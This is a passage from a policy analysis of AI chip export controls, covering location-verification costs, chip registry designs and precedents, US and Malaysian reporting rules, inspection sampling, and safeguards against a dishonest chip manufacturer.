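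Another objection is commercial. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers doubt the security and privacy of US technology. Some might choose Huawei instead. Huawei's chips were well behind NVIDIA's when Transformer discussed this risk in 2025, which limits how many buyers would switch, but nobody has measured the effect. NVIDIA's requirement for foreign cloud companies may cause some of the same distrust whether or not the bill passes.

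### What the methods cost

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signals from the chip with the alternatives in the bill, which are inspections and sworn company statements. It found that the signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* also reports this finding and adds that the signals give a warning only after a chip has been diverted and cannot disconnect the chip.

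Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The annual figure corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. It depends mainly on how many places need a landmark rather than how many chips there are. Spread over a million exported chips, it comes to $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year. Using existing cloud servers as landmarks, as the H100 prototype did, could reduce the annual cost.

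Inspections become more expensive with every additional site and visit. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for 10 full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This estimate covers writing the regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, so most of the cost of checking chips would fall on exporters and their customers.

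The low cost per chip doesn't include the work of following up on failed tests. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to respond or responded slowly in a week, someone would have to explain 10,000 cases. Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous delay tests, occasional video checks, and on-site inspections for high-risk exports and anomalies that remain unexplained.

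## Chip registries: proposals, precedents and reports already required

Delay tests and site inspections require a list of the chips that should be at each site. A chip registry would provide this list for a whole country or several. Researchers have published registry designs since at least 2023, and governments already collect some of the information for other purposes.

### Who would register chips, and when

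The earliest proposals treat the registry as one part of a larger scheme. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes verifying limits on training large models by inspecting samples of chips. Inspectors would need a directory tracking chip ownership from the factory through later sales, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security run the registry. Companies would report exports and later transfers of controlled chips, and the Bureau would check a random sample on site.

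A list of chip owners or exporters does not show who is renting the chips. A more detailed proposal for an international non-profit register includes rentals and specifies who reports each event.

| Event | Who reports it | What the report involves |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Manufacturer | Sends the chip's identifier and details to the register |
| Sale | Buyer, and preferably the seller too | Confirms the transfer, for example within seven days |
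| Rental | Cloud company | Names the customer within about seven days, and reports any change to the end date |
| Destruction, loss or theft | Holder | Explains what happened; a large loss may lead to an investigation |
| Sale to a low-risk owner, such as someone who plays video games | Retailer | Records an order number, after which tracking stops |

The buyer has to confirm a sale because a dishonest seller could otherwise name a buyer that never received the chips. A buyer can also prove possession by having each chip sign a nonce, but a seller cannot prove that it no longer has a chip. Distributors rarely unpack what they sell, so for them the register would have to rely on statements from the buyer and seller.

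Rentals would produce far more reports than sales. If each of a million chips changed tenant once a day, the register would receive 365 million reports a year. The design therefore has cloud companies report automatically and allows shorter entries for low-risk rentals. The register would also have to handle two temporary transfers at once, as in the hypothetical case, where the cloud company leases the server from its owner and rents the GPUs to the developer.

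The strictest of the four options for access would let each government see only the chips on its own territory. The others would open the register to all governments in a treaty, to approved organisations, or to the public. The design's preferred option is public access, which would let outsiders spot false entries but would also tell competitors how much computing power a company has, and thieves where to find it. A register could instead publish totals for each company and show individual chip identifiers only to inspectors.

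To encourage accurate reporting, the manufacturer could pay a deposit of perhaps 5 percent of each chip's price, which the register would return to the holder over five years. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. That might be enough to get an honest company to keep its records up to date, and an unclaimed payment would show that a record had lapsed. But a smuggler would lose at most $2,000 per chip, and could recover that from any buyer willing to pay 5 percent above the normal price.

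Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider agreements between governments that might cheat. Inspectors would first locate the chips by checking holders' declarations or monitoring chip factories. Security cameras or signed location reports would then show whether the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which are hard to detect partly because developers can increasingly split one training run across several smaller sites. Inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access, but remote location checks first need better protection for the chips' keys.

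Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and two of the ratings concern information that a register of rentals would need. Cloud companies' billing records are rated currently deployable because the companies already log chip-hours and chip types, though each company's records cover only its own customers. Identity checks on customers are rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new research. The difficulty is coordinating the checks between cloud companies, and a shared register could help by adding up what each customer rents across them.

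Counting operations on the chip is rated lower, as "requires R&D". Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and wide deployment another 4 years. A register that records only identifiers and parties could be set up before on-chip counting is ready.

### Registers of aircraft, ships and vehicles

Like AI chips, aircraft, ships and vehicles are valuable and movable, and most countries have registered them for decades. A register entry often proves less than people assume.

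| Register | Does an entry prove title? | Does it record secured loans? | Does it name the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft register | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| International Registry of aircraft and engines | No | Yes | No |
| Britain's main ship register | It is good evidence, which a court can overturn | Yes | Not necessarily |
| US state vehicle titles | It is good evidence, which a court can overturn | Yes | No |
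| British vehicle register | No | No | It names the "keeper" |

Under US law, an aircraft's registration certificate is not evidence of ownership in a dispute about ownership. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the register, also files bills of sale and loan documents, and a buyer's lawyer would read those. The International Registry, created by a 2001 treaty, lists claims by lenders and leasing companies. It does not check whether a claim is valid, but an earlier entry generally has priority over a later one. Large engines have their own entries because airlines move them between aircraft.

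Only US citizens, residents and certain companies can register an aircraft in the United States, so foreign owners often transfer title to an American trust company. Police who seize one of these aircraft might find only the trustee's name in the register. One trust company registered more than a thousand aircraft to a small Texas town without an airport. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Aviation Administration relied largely on applicants' own statements, which left the register open to fraud.

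A large merchant ship has a seven-digit number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that stays the same when its name, flag or owner changes. Ships on international voyages also carry a history that lists the registered owner, any company that has chartered the ship without a crew, and the company responsible for its safe operation. The registered owner is often a shell company in Liberia or the Marshall Islands that owns only one ship. This can be a lawful way to separate risks, as with the special-purpose companies that own GPUs, but it also helps tankers evade sanctions. Some of these tankers have used the IMO numbers of scrapped ships.

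Vehicle registers have similar problems. Thieves copy the identification number of a legitimate car onto a stolen one of the same model. Some Americans have formed companies in Montana, which has no general sales tax, to own cars that they drive in other states. Britain avoids part of the problem by recording who is responsible for keeping a vehicle rather than who owns it, and its registration document warns that it is not proof of ownership.

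### Which features suit chips

Each GPU should have its own entry, as an aircraft engine does, because repairs and resale can separate it from its server. The manufacturer should assign the identifier, which, like a ship's IMO number, should never change. A GPU's identity is harder to fake than a car's or a ship's, because a thief who copies the number still needs the GPU's private key to sign a nonce.

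Smugglers could also use the identifiers of scrapped chips to disguise smuggled ones. To prevent this, the register's operator could require recyclers to confirm that they have destroyed a chip, then reject any later entry with the same identifier.

Registries go out of date unless somebody updates them. In 2010 the FAA lacked reliable details for about a third of the roughly 357,000 registered aircraft, and began requiring owners to renew their registrations. A modern GPU could renew its own entry every month by signing a nonce, but its holder would still have to confirm the names of the owner and operator.

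Chips are harder to observe than the other property. A police officer can read a number plate from across the street, and a port official can read the number on a hull, but a GPU is inside a server in a locked building. Chips are also numerous. At the failure rate of roughly 9 percent a year that McNulty gives, a register of a million GPUs would have to record about 90,000 failures a year, or 250 a day. Clerks could not keep up by hand, so operators' maintenance software would have to submit the changes.

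A chip register would probably do better to record each party's claim and the document behind it, as the aircraft registers do, than to certify title. Certifying title would require its staff to read sale contracts and decide whether a lease was really a loan. With the claims on record, an inspector would at least know whom to ask about a chip's ownership.

### The monthly reports under section 743.10

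The US rule that restricts remote access to chips also created a reporting duty. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the required reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or party making a transfer within the country files them.

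Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so the first reports, covering late November 2026, would have been due on 1 December. National Law Review (2026) lists the required contents. The entries below describe a hypothetical shipment of 1,000 GPUs to the Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | A US server maker and the Malaysian subsidiary |
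| Their ultimate parents | The server maker itself and the US cloud company |
| Ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export classification, to the paragraph | 3A090.a |
| Product name and SKU (the seller's stock code) | B200, with a code that is the same for all 1,000 |
| TPP | About 36,000 for each GPU |
| Quantity | 1,000 |
| Transaction date | 3 December 2026 |

None of these fields identifies an individual chip. If investigators found a B200 in Shenzhen, the reports would give them a list of companies that had received that product but would not show which company had lost this one. They would have to ask NVIDIA or the server maker to trace the GPU's identifier, which would work only if somebody had recorded it at dispatch. A field for identifiers would be simple to add, since a server maker can read them while testing its machines. The Bureau is accepting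 comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The reports still give the name of each party's ultimate parent, which company registers often lack. But they cover only part of the trade. A shipment to a Malaysian-owned company needs a licence instead, and one to Germany normally needs neither a licence nor a report. Moving a GPU between two data centres of the same company might not count as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that the exemption does not override other export controls.

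The Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations also contain an older model for linking reports to inspections. Section 743.2 sets special reporting requirements for high-performance computers so that officials can verify the computers after shipment.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is considering a law to collect similar information from the importing side. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani. The government also wants to know each site's location and which operators and large cloud companies are behind it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects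 were operating by then.

Johari justified the plan by saying that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Counting imports would reveal this only if the government also knew how many GPUs had left or remained. Power readings give a rough check, but Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, considers it virtually impossible to work out the number of GPUs from them alone. For example, a 15-megawatt reading could come from 10,000 GPUs drawing 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 20,000 drawing half as much because they are often idle.

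Johari told The Star that the duty will apply only to GPUs under US export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre with only Huawei chips would therefore have nothing to declare. He has not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect sites. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval.

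An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that landlords may know little about the final users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. He recommended a secure reporting channel that would identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information.

On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of companies importing NVIDIA's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials need the names to create entries in a public registry and monitor whether the equipment leaves the country.

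The US government could take some of the names from licence applications and the section 743.10 reports. Neither source would help much with chips that arrived before 19 November 2026, because most shipments to Malaysia did not need a licence before that date. For those chips, Malaysia would need sales records from NVIDIA and the server makers. Malaysia's customs declarations may be of limited use, because customs codes usually put AI servers in the same broad category as other computers.

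### Entering chips already sold

Any new registry would face Malaysia's problem on a larger scale, with millions of chips already in use. The factory records and holders' declarations that Scher and Thiergart describe would work best together, because each can expose gaps in the other:

1. Manufacturers give the registry the identifier and first buyer of every chip they have sold.
2. Holders declare their chips by a set date.
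3. The registry matches the two lists.
4. Its staff ask the first buyer of each unmatched chip where it went, then ask the next buyer, and so on.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million chips of one model. Holders declare 930,000 and show that another 30,000 have gone to recyclers. The registry then has 40,000 chips to trace. It also has to investigate any chip that two companies declare, because the duplicate could be a clerical error or a sign that one of them has a replica.

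A company with smuggled chips will not declare them voluntarily. Others might stay silent because they fear a penalty for a past mistake, so a short amnesty for record-keeping errors could encourage more of them to declare their chips. Extending the amnesty to diverted chips would reward smugglers. The manufacturer could also refuse warranty repairs for undeclared chips, though this would matter less to companies with older chips.

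Some older models, such as the A100, do not support attestation, so inspectors would have to rely on labels and paperwork. If the number of chips in use doubled every year, those sold before the registry opened would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, and an even smaller share of the computing power. This is a reason to start with new chips and add the old ones gradually. Ansari warns that a few companies may not dominate chip manufacturing for much longer, and a complete factory list will be harder to compile once there are more manufacturers.

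### What random checks can find

An inspector can test a registry by checking a random sample of the registered chips. If 1 percent of them are missing, the probability that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An inspector who checks 300 chips therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

| Share of registered chips missing | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
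|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the missing share, and the size of the registry hardly affects it. With 1 percent of chips missing, a registry of 10,000 chips needs 294 checks and one of 10 million needs 299. Sampling therefore takes little work, but a small percentage of a large registry can be many chips. If 10,000 chips were missing from a registry of 10 million, 300 checks would have only a 26 percent chance of finding one. If those chips were H100s, they would be about thirteen times the number needed to exceed the US remote-access threshold.

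The calculation assumes that the inspector picks individual chips from the whole registry. To save on travel, an inspector might instead pick 10 of 100 equally large data centres and check 30 chips at each. If one data centre has sold all its chips and the others still have all of theirs, 1 percent of the total is missing, as before, but the inspector has only a 10 percent chance of visiting that data centre.

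Errors in the registry can also hide a diversion. If 9 percent of GPUs fail and leave their servers each year, and the entries are three months out of date, about 2.25 percent of the entries will list GPUs that are no longer there. In a sample of 300 entries, about seven GPUs would then be missing for innocent reasons and three because someone had smuggled them. The inspector would have to follow up all ten, and a dishonest operator could claim that the smuggled GPUs had been removed for repair. Prompt reporting of repairs therefore matters as much as the number of inspections.

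Sampling a registry cannot find chips that were never registered, however large the sample. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered GPUs in one building and 5,000 unregistered ones in another. The inspector draws 300 registry entries, finds every GPU and has each one sign a nonce. All the results are correct, but the inspector could not have selected any of the other 5,000 GPUs because they have no registry entries.

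Warehouse auditors check a stock list in both directions. They look for listed items on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and see whether the list includes them. An inspector could likewise open a randomly chosen rack and look up its GPUs in the registry. This finds unregistered chips in buildings the inspector can enter, but not in undeclared buildings. For those, the best evidence is a gap between the factory's output and the registry, or a tip from someone who works in the building. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective.

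## A record that keeps the parties separate

A registry's designer must also decide what each entry means. If each GPU in the hypothetical server had a single "owner" field, one clerk might enter the leasing company, which has title, and another the cloud company, which controls the machine. The registry could instead keep a file for each chip, made up of separate signed statements that each describe one party's connection to it. The design below combines parts of several existing standards, none of which proposes such a record for AI chips.

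### What a statement contains

This example concerns title to one of the eight GPUs. The dates here and in the later examples are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chip | Entity ID of GPU 1 |
| Party | Leasing company, by its company identifier |
| Role | Title-holder |
| Issuer | Hardware company; the leasing company also signs |
| Evidence | Hash of the bill of sale, which lists GPU 1 |
| Start date | 15 March 2027 |
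| End date | None yet |
| Basis | Documented |

The basis has three possible values. "Attested" means the chip signed a fresh nonce and a verifier checked the reply. "Documented" means the issuer has identified a document that an inspector can ask to see, and the hash would reveal any later change to it. "Declared" means only the issuer's word supports the claim.

A company's signature does not make a statement attested, because the company can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a format for signed digital statements called verifiable credentials. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) similarly states that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

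The record also needs the date each statement arrived, and someone other than the issuer should supply it. Otherwise, a company under investigation in June could file a statement of a sale with a start date in March, and nobody could tell that it had written the statement three months late.

### Who is competent to issue each statement

The best issuer of a statement is usually the party with first-hand knowledge of the facts. A second signature is most useful when it comes from someone who would be harmed if the statement were false.

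| Subject | Issuer | Who or what can confirm it | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Manufacturer | The chip, by signing a nonce | Attested |
| Title | Seller | Buyer | Documented |
| Claim under a loan | Lender | Borrower | Documented |
| Operation | Operator | Title-holder, from the lease | Documented |
| Presence in a building | Landlord | An inspector, or roughly a delay test | Declared |
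| Tenancy | Operator | Tenant | Documented |
| Tenant's ultimate parent | Tenant | The parent | Documented or declared |

For some subjects, who can end a statement matters more than who can start one. The bank should have to sign before its claim on the server ends, since the leasing company could sell the server for more if the claim disappeared early. Title ends when the title-holder signs a sale to someone else. Operation can end without any document, for example when a cloud company goes out of business, so statements about it could expire after 90 days unless the operator renews them.

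The landlord can probably confirm only that a particular server arrived, because its staff don't open the case. To connect the landlord's statement with GPU 1, the registry would need the server maker's signed list of components, including any later changes.

The Open Compute Project's draft describes certificates that an operator or tenant adds to a device. Such certificates are not evidence of a contract, so an operator's certificate on a GPU would support the operator's statement about operating it but could not replace the lease.

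### Standards for the chip's own statement

Identity has the most developed standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines seven roles. In the hypothetical case, the GPU is the Attester. The GPU company is both the Endorser, which vouches for the GPU's key, and the Reference Value Provider, which supplies the good firmware values. A Verifier checks the GPU's evidence, and a Relying Party, such as an inspector, acts on the result. The Verifier Owner and the Relying Party Owner are the administrators who set the policies for checking evidence and for using results, and they need not own the GPU.

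A result can reach the inspector in two ways. In the "passport" model, the cloud company gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the inspector receives the GPU's evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is convenient for a lender that will accept a week-old result. The background-check model is better for an inspector, because a cloud company that holds its own results can withhold the failed ones.

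Birkholz and colleagues recognise that a manufacturer's endorsement doesn't show who owns a device. Their example is an enterprise that wants to admit to its network only the laptops it legally owns. Every healthy laptop of the same make would pass the manufacturer's check, so the enterprise needs information about individual devices, such as their public keys. They add that owners often want to run their own Endorser, which would vouch only for their own devices. The leasing company could do this for its GPUs, but outsiders would have to trust its claim to own them. The architecture also has no roles for a bank, a landlord or a tenant.

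"The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)" (RFC 9711), which defines the format of NVIDIA's results, uses "entity" only for hardware and software, never for a person or organisation. A registry could define an "operator" field in a profile, a set of rules for one use of the token. But software normally has to ignore fields it does not recognise, so an older program might accept a token even if the operator is on a restricted list.

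The standard also allows a semi-permanent identifier, which may change when a device gets a new owner. If a GPU had one, the bank could see from a changed identifier that something had happened to its collateral, but not who the new owner was. The claims NVIDIA publishes for its GPUs don't include this identifier.

### Credentials for companies

The other statements need a reliable way to identify the company that signs them. One candidate is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character company code that regulators called for after the global financial crisis. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a credential that lets a company prove by signature that an LEI belongs to it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), in Switzerland, runs both systems. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Primary Document* (2026) describes a chain of trust from GLEIF to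 qualified issuers, to companies, and to the people who represent them. A representative's credential can cover an official position or a more limited function, so the leasing company could authorise its head of purchasing to sign for title.

GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how a company gets its credential:

1. The company appoints representatives, at least three if it has enough suitable staff.
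2. The issuer checks that each representative is a real person, for example from a government digital identity.
3. In a live video meeting, without filters or avatars, the representatives use their private keys to sign a challenge created for that meeting.
4. Two of the issuer's staff sign the credential, and the representatives sign to accept it.

If there are two or more representatives, at least two must sign, so one dishonest employee could not accept a credential alone. A registry could also require two signatures on a sale. The credential would also name the company, which the public keys in ownership vouchers need not do.

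A vLEI contains no information about chips. According to GLEIF, a valid credential does not mean that a company is honest, safe to do business with or compliant with any law. However, the issuer can attach further credentials to a vLEI, and one of these could identify the developer's ultimate parent. The LEI database already records relationships between companies. These mostly follow the accounts, so the listed parent is the one that includes the company in its consolidated figures. A US licensing officer might identify a different parent.

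A company credential can also become invalid while the statements signed with it are still true. The company's LEI must remain active, and if the foundation withdraws an issuer's status, every company credential from that issuer becomes invalid after 90 days. A loan on a server may last five years, so the registry would need proof that the bank's credential was valid when the bank signed.

A public log could provide that proof. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) describes a service that records signed statements about goods in a supply chain, and compares the process to notarisation. The service checks each statement against its policy before adding it to the ledger. The policy could require a current company credential and a complete set of fields, and the ledger could show when each statement arrived. But like a notary witnessing a signature, the service would not check whether the contents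 were true, so the leasing company and a dealer could each register a well-formed claim to the same GPU.

W3C's format fits the statements themselves better than the token does. According to W3C, its standard properties include the issuer, the subject and the start date, and developers can define others. An "evidence" property holds material that helps a reader judge the claims. The format became a full standard in 2025, and Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* quotes the consortium's chief executive listing organisations and "Smart Things" among its uses. The format has no agreed vocabulary for title, operation or tenancy of an AI chip, so somebody would have to write one. The vLEI also uses a different credential format, so the registry's software would have to handle both.

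### One GPU through six events

GPU 1's file would grow as follows:

1. **12 January 2027, manufacture.** The GPU company certifies the GPU's key and files its entity ID.
2. **15 March, sale.** The hardware company files two statements, one for its own purchase of the GPU in February and one for the sale of the finished server to the leasing company. Each buyer also signs.
3. **16 March, pledge.** The bank files its claim with a hash of the loan agreement.
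4. **5 April, start of operation.** The cloud company switches on the server in Singapore and files a statement based on its lease. The property company declares that the server is in its building, and GPU 1 signs its first nonce there.
5. **3 May, rental.** The cloud company files a tenancy for the AI developer until 31 October, and the developer also signs.
6. **1 September, change of parent.** The developer's parent in Dubai sells it to a company with its headquarters in Shenzhen. The developer files a statement about its new parent.

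In the table, a dash means that the event does not change the entry.

| Event | Device credential | Title-holder | Lender | Operator and place | Tenant | Tenant's ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Issued | GPU company | None | None | None | None |
| Sale | — | Leasing company | — | — | — | — |
| Pledge | — | — | Bank | — | — | — |
| Start of operation | — | — | — | Cloud company, Singapore | — | — |
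| Rental | — | — | — | — | AI developer | Dubai company |
| Change of parent | — | — | — | — | — | Shenzhen company |

None of the five later events changes the device credential. An "owner" field would also stay the same after 15 March, so a registry with only that field would not record the event that matters most to an export-control agency.

The September statement concerns only the developer. The tenancy entry contains the developer's LEI, and anyone who looks up that LEI finds the new parent. A single filing therefore updates the developer's ownership information for all eight GPUs, and would do the same for 8,000.

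The change of parent would not necessarily require a US licence. Even if the eight GPUs are B200s, their combined TPP is about 288,000, or 2.4 percent of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the cloud company would have to add up everything else it provides to the Shenzhen company's group. The old "owner" field would not have prompted it to do so.

### Contradictions the record would expose

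Suppose the hardware company signs GPU 1 over to the leasing company on 15 March and to a dealer on 2 April. If both buyers file, the record will show two title-holders with no sale from one to the other. An honest buyer has a reason to file quickly, because an early entry will deter the next buyer.

A second contradiction concerns location. In July, the property company declares that the server is still in Singapore, but a landmark server in Jakarta sends GPU 1 a fresh nonce and receives the GPU's signature on it 2 milliseconds later. Given the speed of light in fibre, the signer is at most 200 km from Jakarta, and Singapore is about 900 km away. Either the GPU has moved or someone has copied its key, so an inspector should visit both places.

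The third involves no hardware. On 1 October, the cloud company declares that none of its tenants has a parent with headquarters in China, which contradicts the developer's own statement of 1 September. The cloud company may simply have relied on its customer check from May. If so, finding the conflict lets it correct the mistake before it buys more chips.

The registry's staff would need rules for such cases, and "the latest entry wins" would be a poor one, since it would let a dishonest seller replace a genuine sale with a false one. These rules would be safer:

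- Nobody deletes a statement. A correction is a new statement that refers to the old one.
- Only the issuer, its legal successor or a court can end a lender's claim.
- A chip's signature takes priority over paperwork on identity and maximum distance. It has no weight on title or tenancy.
- Conflicting claims to title both stay in the file, marked as disputed, until the parties agree or a court decides.
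- A dispute over title does not make the chip fail attestation.

The last rule protects operators from sabotage. If a dispute could stop a server from working, a competitor could file a false claim to shut it down. The registry could also discourage nuisance claims by requiring claimants to submit a document signed by someone already listed in the chip's title history.

Some false records would contain no contradiction. Suppose the cloud company's tenant is a new Singapore company whose only director is a nominee for a firm in Shenzhen. The director is a real person, so the company gets its credential, and it declares that it has no parent. The cloud company truthfully names it as the tenant, and nobody else in the record knows about the Shenzhen firm. Comparing statements can expose a false record only if at least one honest issuer knows the relevant fact.

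### Who should see what

An inspector needs much more of this information than a prospective buyer does. A reasonable division would be:

| Reader | Should see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | All statements about chips subject to its rules, with tenants' names when it has a stated reason | Tenants' data and models |
| Lender | Identity, title, other loans, operator and building for its own collateral | Tenants' names |
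| Buyer | Identity, revocation status, title history and unpaid loans for the chips on offer | The operator's customers |
| Public | Totals by country and chip model | Individual chips and their locations |

A buyer must be able to see the bank's claim, because it might otherwise pay for a server that the bank could later seize. The seller could give the buyer temporary access, and a refusal would be a warning. The agency's searches should also be logged, since an official with access to every tenancy could learn which developer was preparing a large training run.

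Tenants need their own view of the record. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that cloud operators show customers a small set of facts, including the vendor, the hardware serial number and the software version. A tenant could use these to confirm that its job is running on the machine the operator promised, without needing to see the bank's loan.

The registry can keep parts of a statement private while the signature still covers them. In a method the IETF calls detached claims, the signed token replaces some of the information with its hash, and that information is sent separately. NVIDIA's attestation results already use this method. The public log could hold the hash of a tenancy statement while the cloud company keeps the text. The agency could later ask for the text and check it against the hash. Each statement would need a long random number mixed in before hashing, because an outsider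 could otherwise hash all of the few million LEIs and find the one that matches.

### Reporting short rentals as totals

For short rentals, monthly totals could replace separate statements. A cloud company with 10,000 GPUs, rented for six hours at a time on average, would have 40,000 rentals a day at full use, or 14.6 million a year. If those rentals came from 300 customer groups, a monthly total for each group would need only 3,600 lines a year. GPU 1's file would then list it as "available for short rentals", and the operator would keep the detailed log in case the agency asked about a particular chip and hour. Rentals of more than, say, 30 days could still have their own statements.

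Each monthly line should include the group's total GPU-hours as well as its highest TPP. The agency cannot check the TPP figures by adding them up, because customers reach their peaks at different times, but it can check GPU-hours this way. In a 30-day month, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the operator has to report every GPU-hour as rented, used in-house, idle or under repair.

Suppose the operator leaves out a restricted customer that had 800 GPUs all month. It must then account for 576,000 GPU-hours, or 8 percent of the total, some other way. If it reports them as idle, the landlord's power readings may not match the report. If it adds them to another customer's line, that customer's invoices will not match, but the agency will find out only if it asks to see the invoices.

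Public totals can also reveal the size of a company's fleet if it is the only large cloud company in its country. The registry could combine neighbouring countries' totals until each published figure covers at least three operators. If a figure covers only three, two of them could still work out the third's share by pooling their numbers.

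## Verification when the manufacturer or another state is not trusted

In the record described above, a chip's signature takes priority over paperwork on questions of identity. That rule works only if the manufacturer certified the chip honestly, and a rival government has reason to doubt this. NVIDIA issues the certificates for its own GPUs, publishes the reference values, answers revocation queries and runs the main verifying service, all under US law. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would depend on an American company at almost every step. An American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China. Governments have abused this kind of trust before. From 1970, US and West German intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold other governments encryption machines with deliberate weaknesses.

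### What a dishonest manufacturer could do

Suppose a treaty requires the United States and China to keep their AI chips at declared sites. China knows that an American company bought 200,000 GPUs. The company installs 150,000 at the declared site and sends 50,000 to a secret one. In place of the missing GPUs, it puts 50,000 keys on an ordinary server at the declared site, and NVIDIA certifies the keys on the US government's orders. Every remote check would pass, including a delay test, because the server is at the declared site.

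| Act | Possible purpose | Remedy | What the remedy could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that is not in a GPU | Hide the removal of real GPUs | Public log of certificates, compared with factory output | Real chips that the factory left out of its records |
| Keep a copy of a real GPU's key | The same | A second key or tag added by inspectors | Tampering between visits |
| Revoke a genuine GPU | Make a rival's chips fail their checks | Independent verifiers with agreed rules on revocation | A key that someone really has copied |
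| Withhold records | Conceal deliveries to its own government | A rule that verifiers reject unlogged certificates | Chips that nobody asks to attest |
| Publish false reference values | Make altered firmware pass | Open firmware that others can compile and hash | Hardware that differs from its published design |

An independent verifier is the easiest remedy to set up. China could write its own checking software, keep its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and save each list of reference values when NVIDIA publishes it. It would then notice later changes to a list, and could keep verifying GPUs if NVIDIA cut off access to its service. The treaty could also count a revoked GPU as present if it signs a nonce, until both sides agree on why it was revoked. But the verifier would still accept a false certificate issued by NVIDIA, because the signature would be genuine.

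### Public logs and joint signing

Websites have had a similar problem. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs from which nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Major browsers now reject certificates that lack proof of logging.

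A log's operator hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any old entry changes the final hash. To prove that a certificate is among a million others, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, one for each level of pairing, and the verifier recomputes the final hash. If two governments compare final hashes every day, the operator can't show each of them a different log.

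A log of chip certificates is useful mainly for comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips made. If the log lists 1,050,000 certificates and inspectors at the factory counted 1,000,000 chips, someone has to explain the extra 50,000 certificates. Individual false certificates are harder to catch. Google can spot a certificate for its own sites that it never requested, but a GPU that does not exist has no owner to report a false one. NVIDIA might object that the log would reveal its production figures.

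A log exposes a false certificate only after the manufacturer has issued it. Joint signing could prevent the false certificate, because several organisations would each hold part of the signing key. In the earlier RSA example, the private key was 7 and the signature on the number 4 was 16. Two organisations could instead hold 9 and 18, whose sum, 27, leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 20. The first raises 4 to the power 9, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 25. The second does the same with the power 18 and gets 31. Multiplying 25 by 31 gives 775, which leaves the correct signature, 16, after division by 33. Neither organisation could have produced this signature alone.

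Other schemes require only some of the organisations to sign.

| Who must sign | Dishonest signers needed for a false certificate | Signers needed to block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China both had to sign, each could veto the other's chips. A third signer would remove the veto, but could help either side cheat. The signers would also need their own staff in the factory, because a signer that saw only a public key and a serial number would be repeating NVIDIA's claim that the key was in the chip.

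### Open designs and closed silicon

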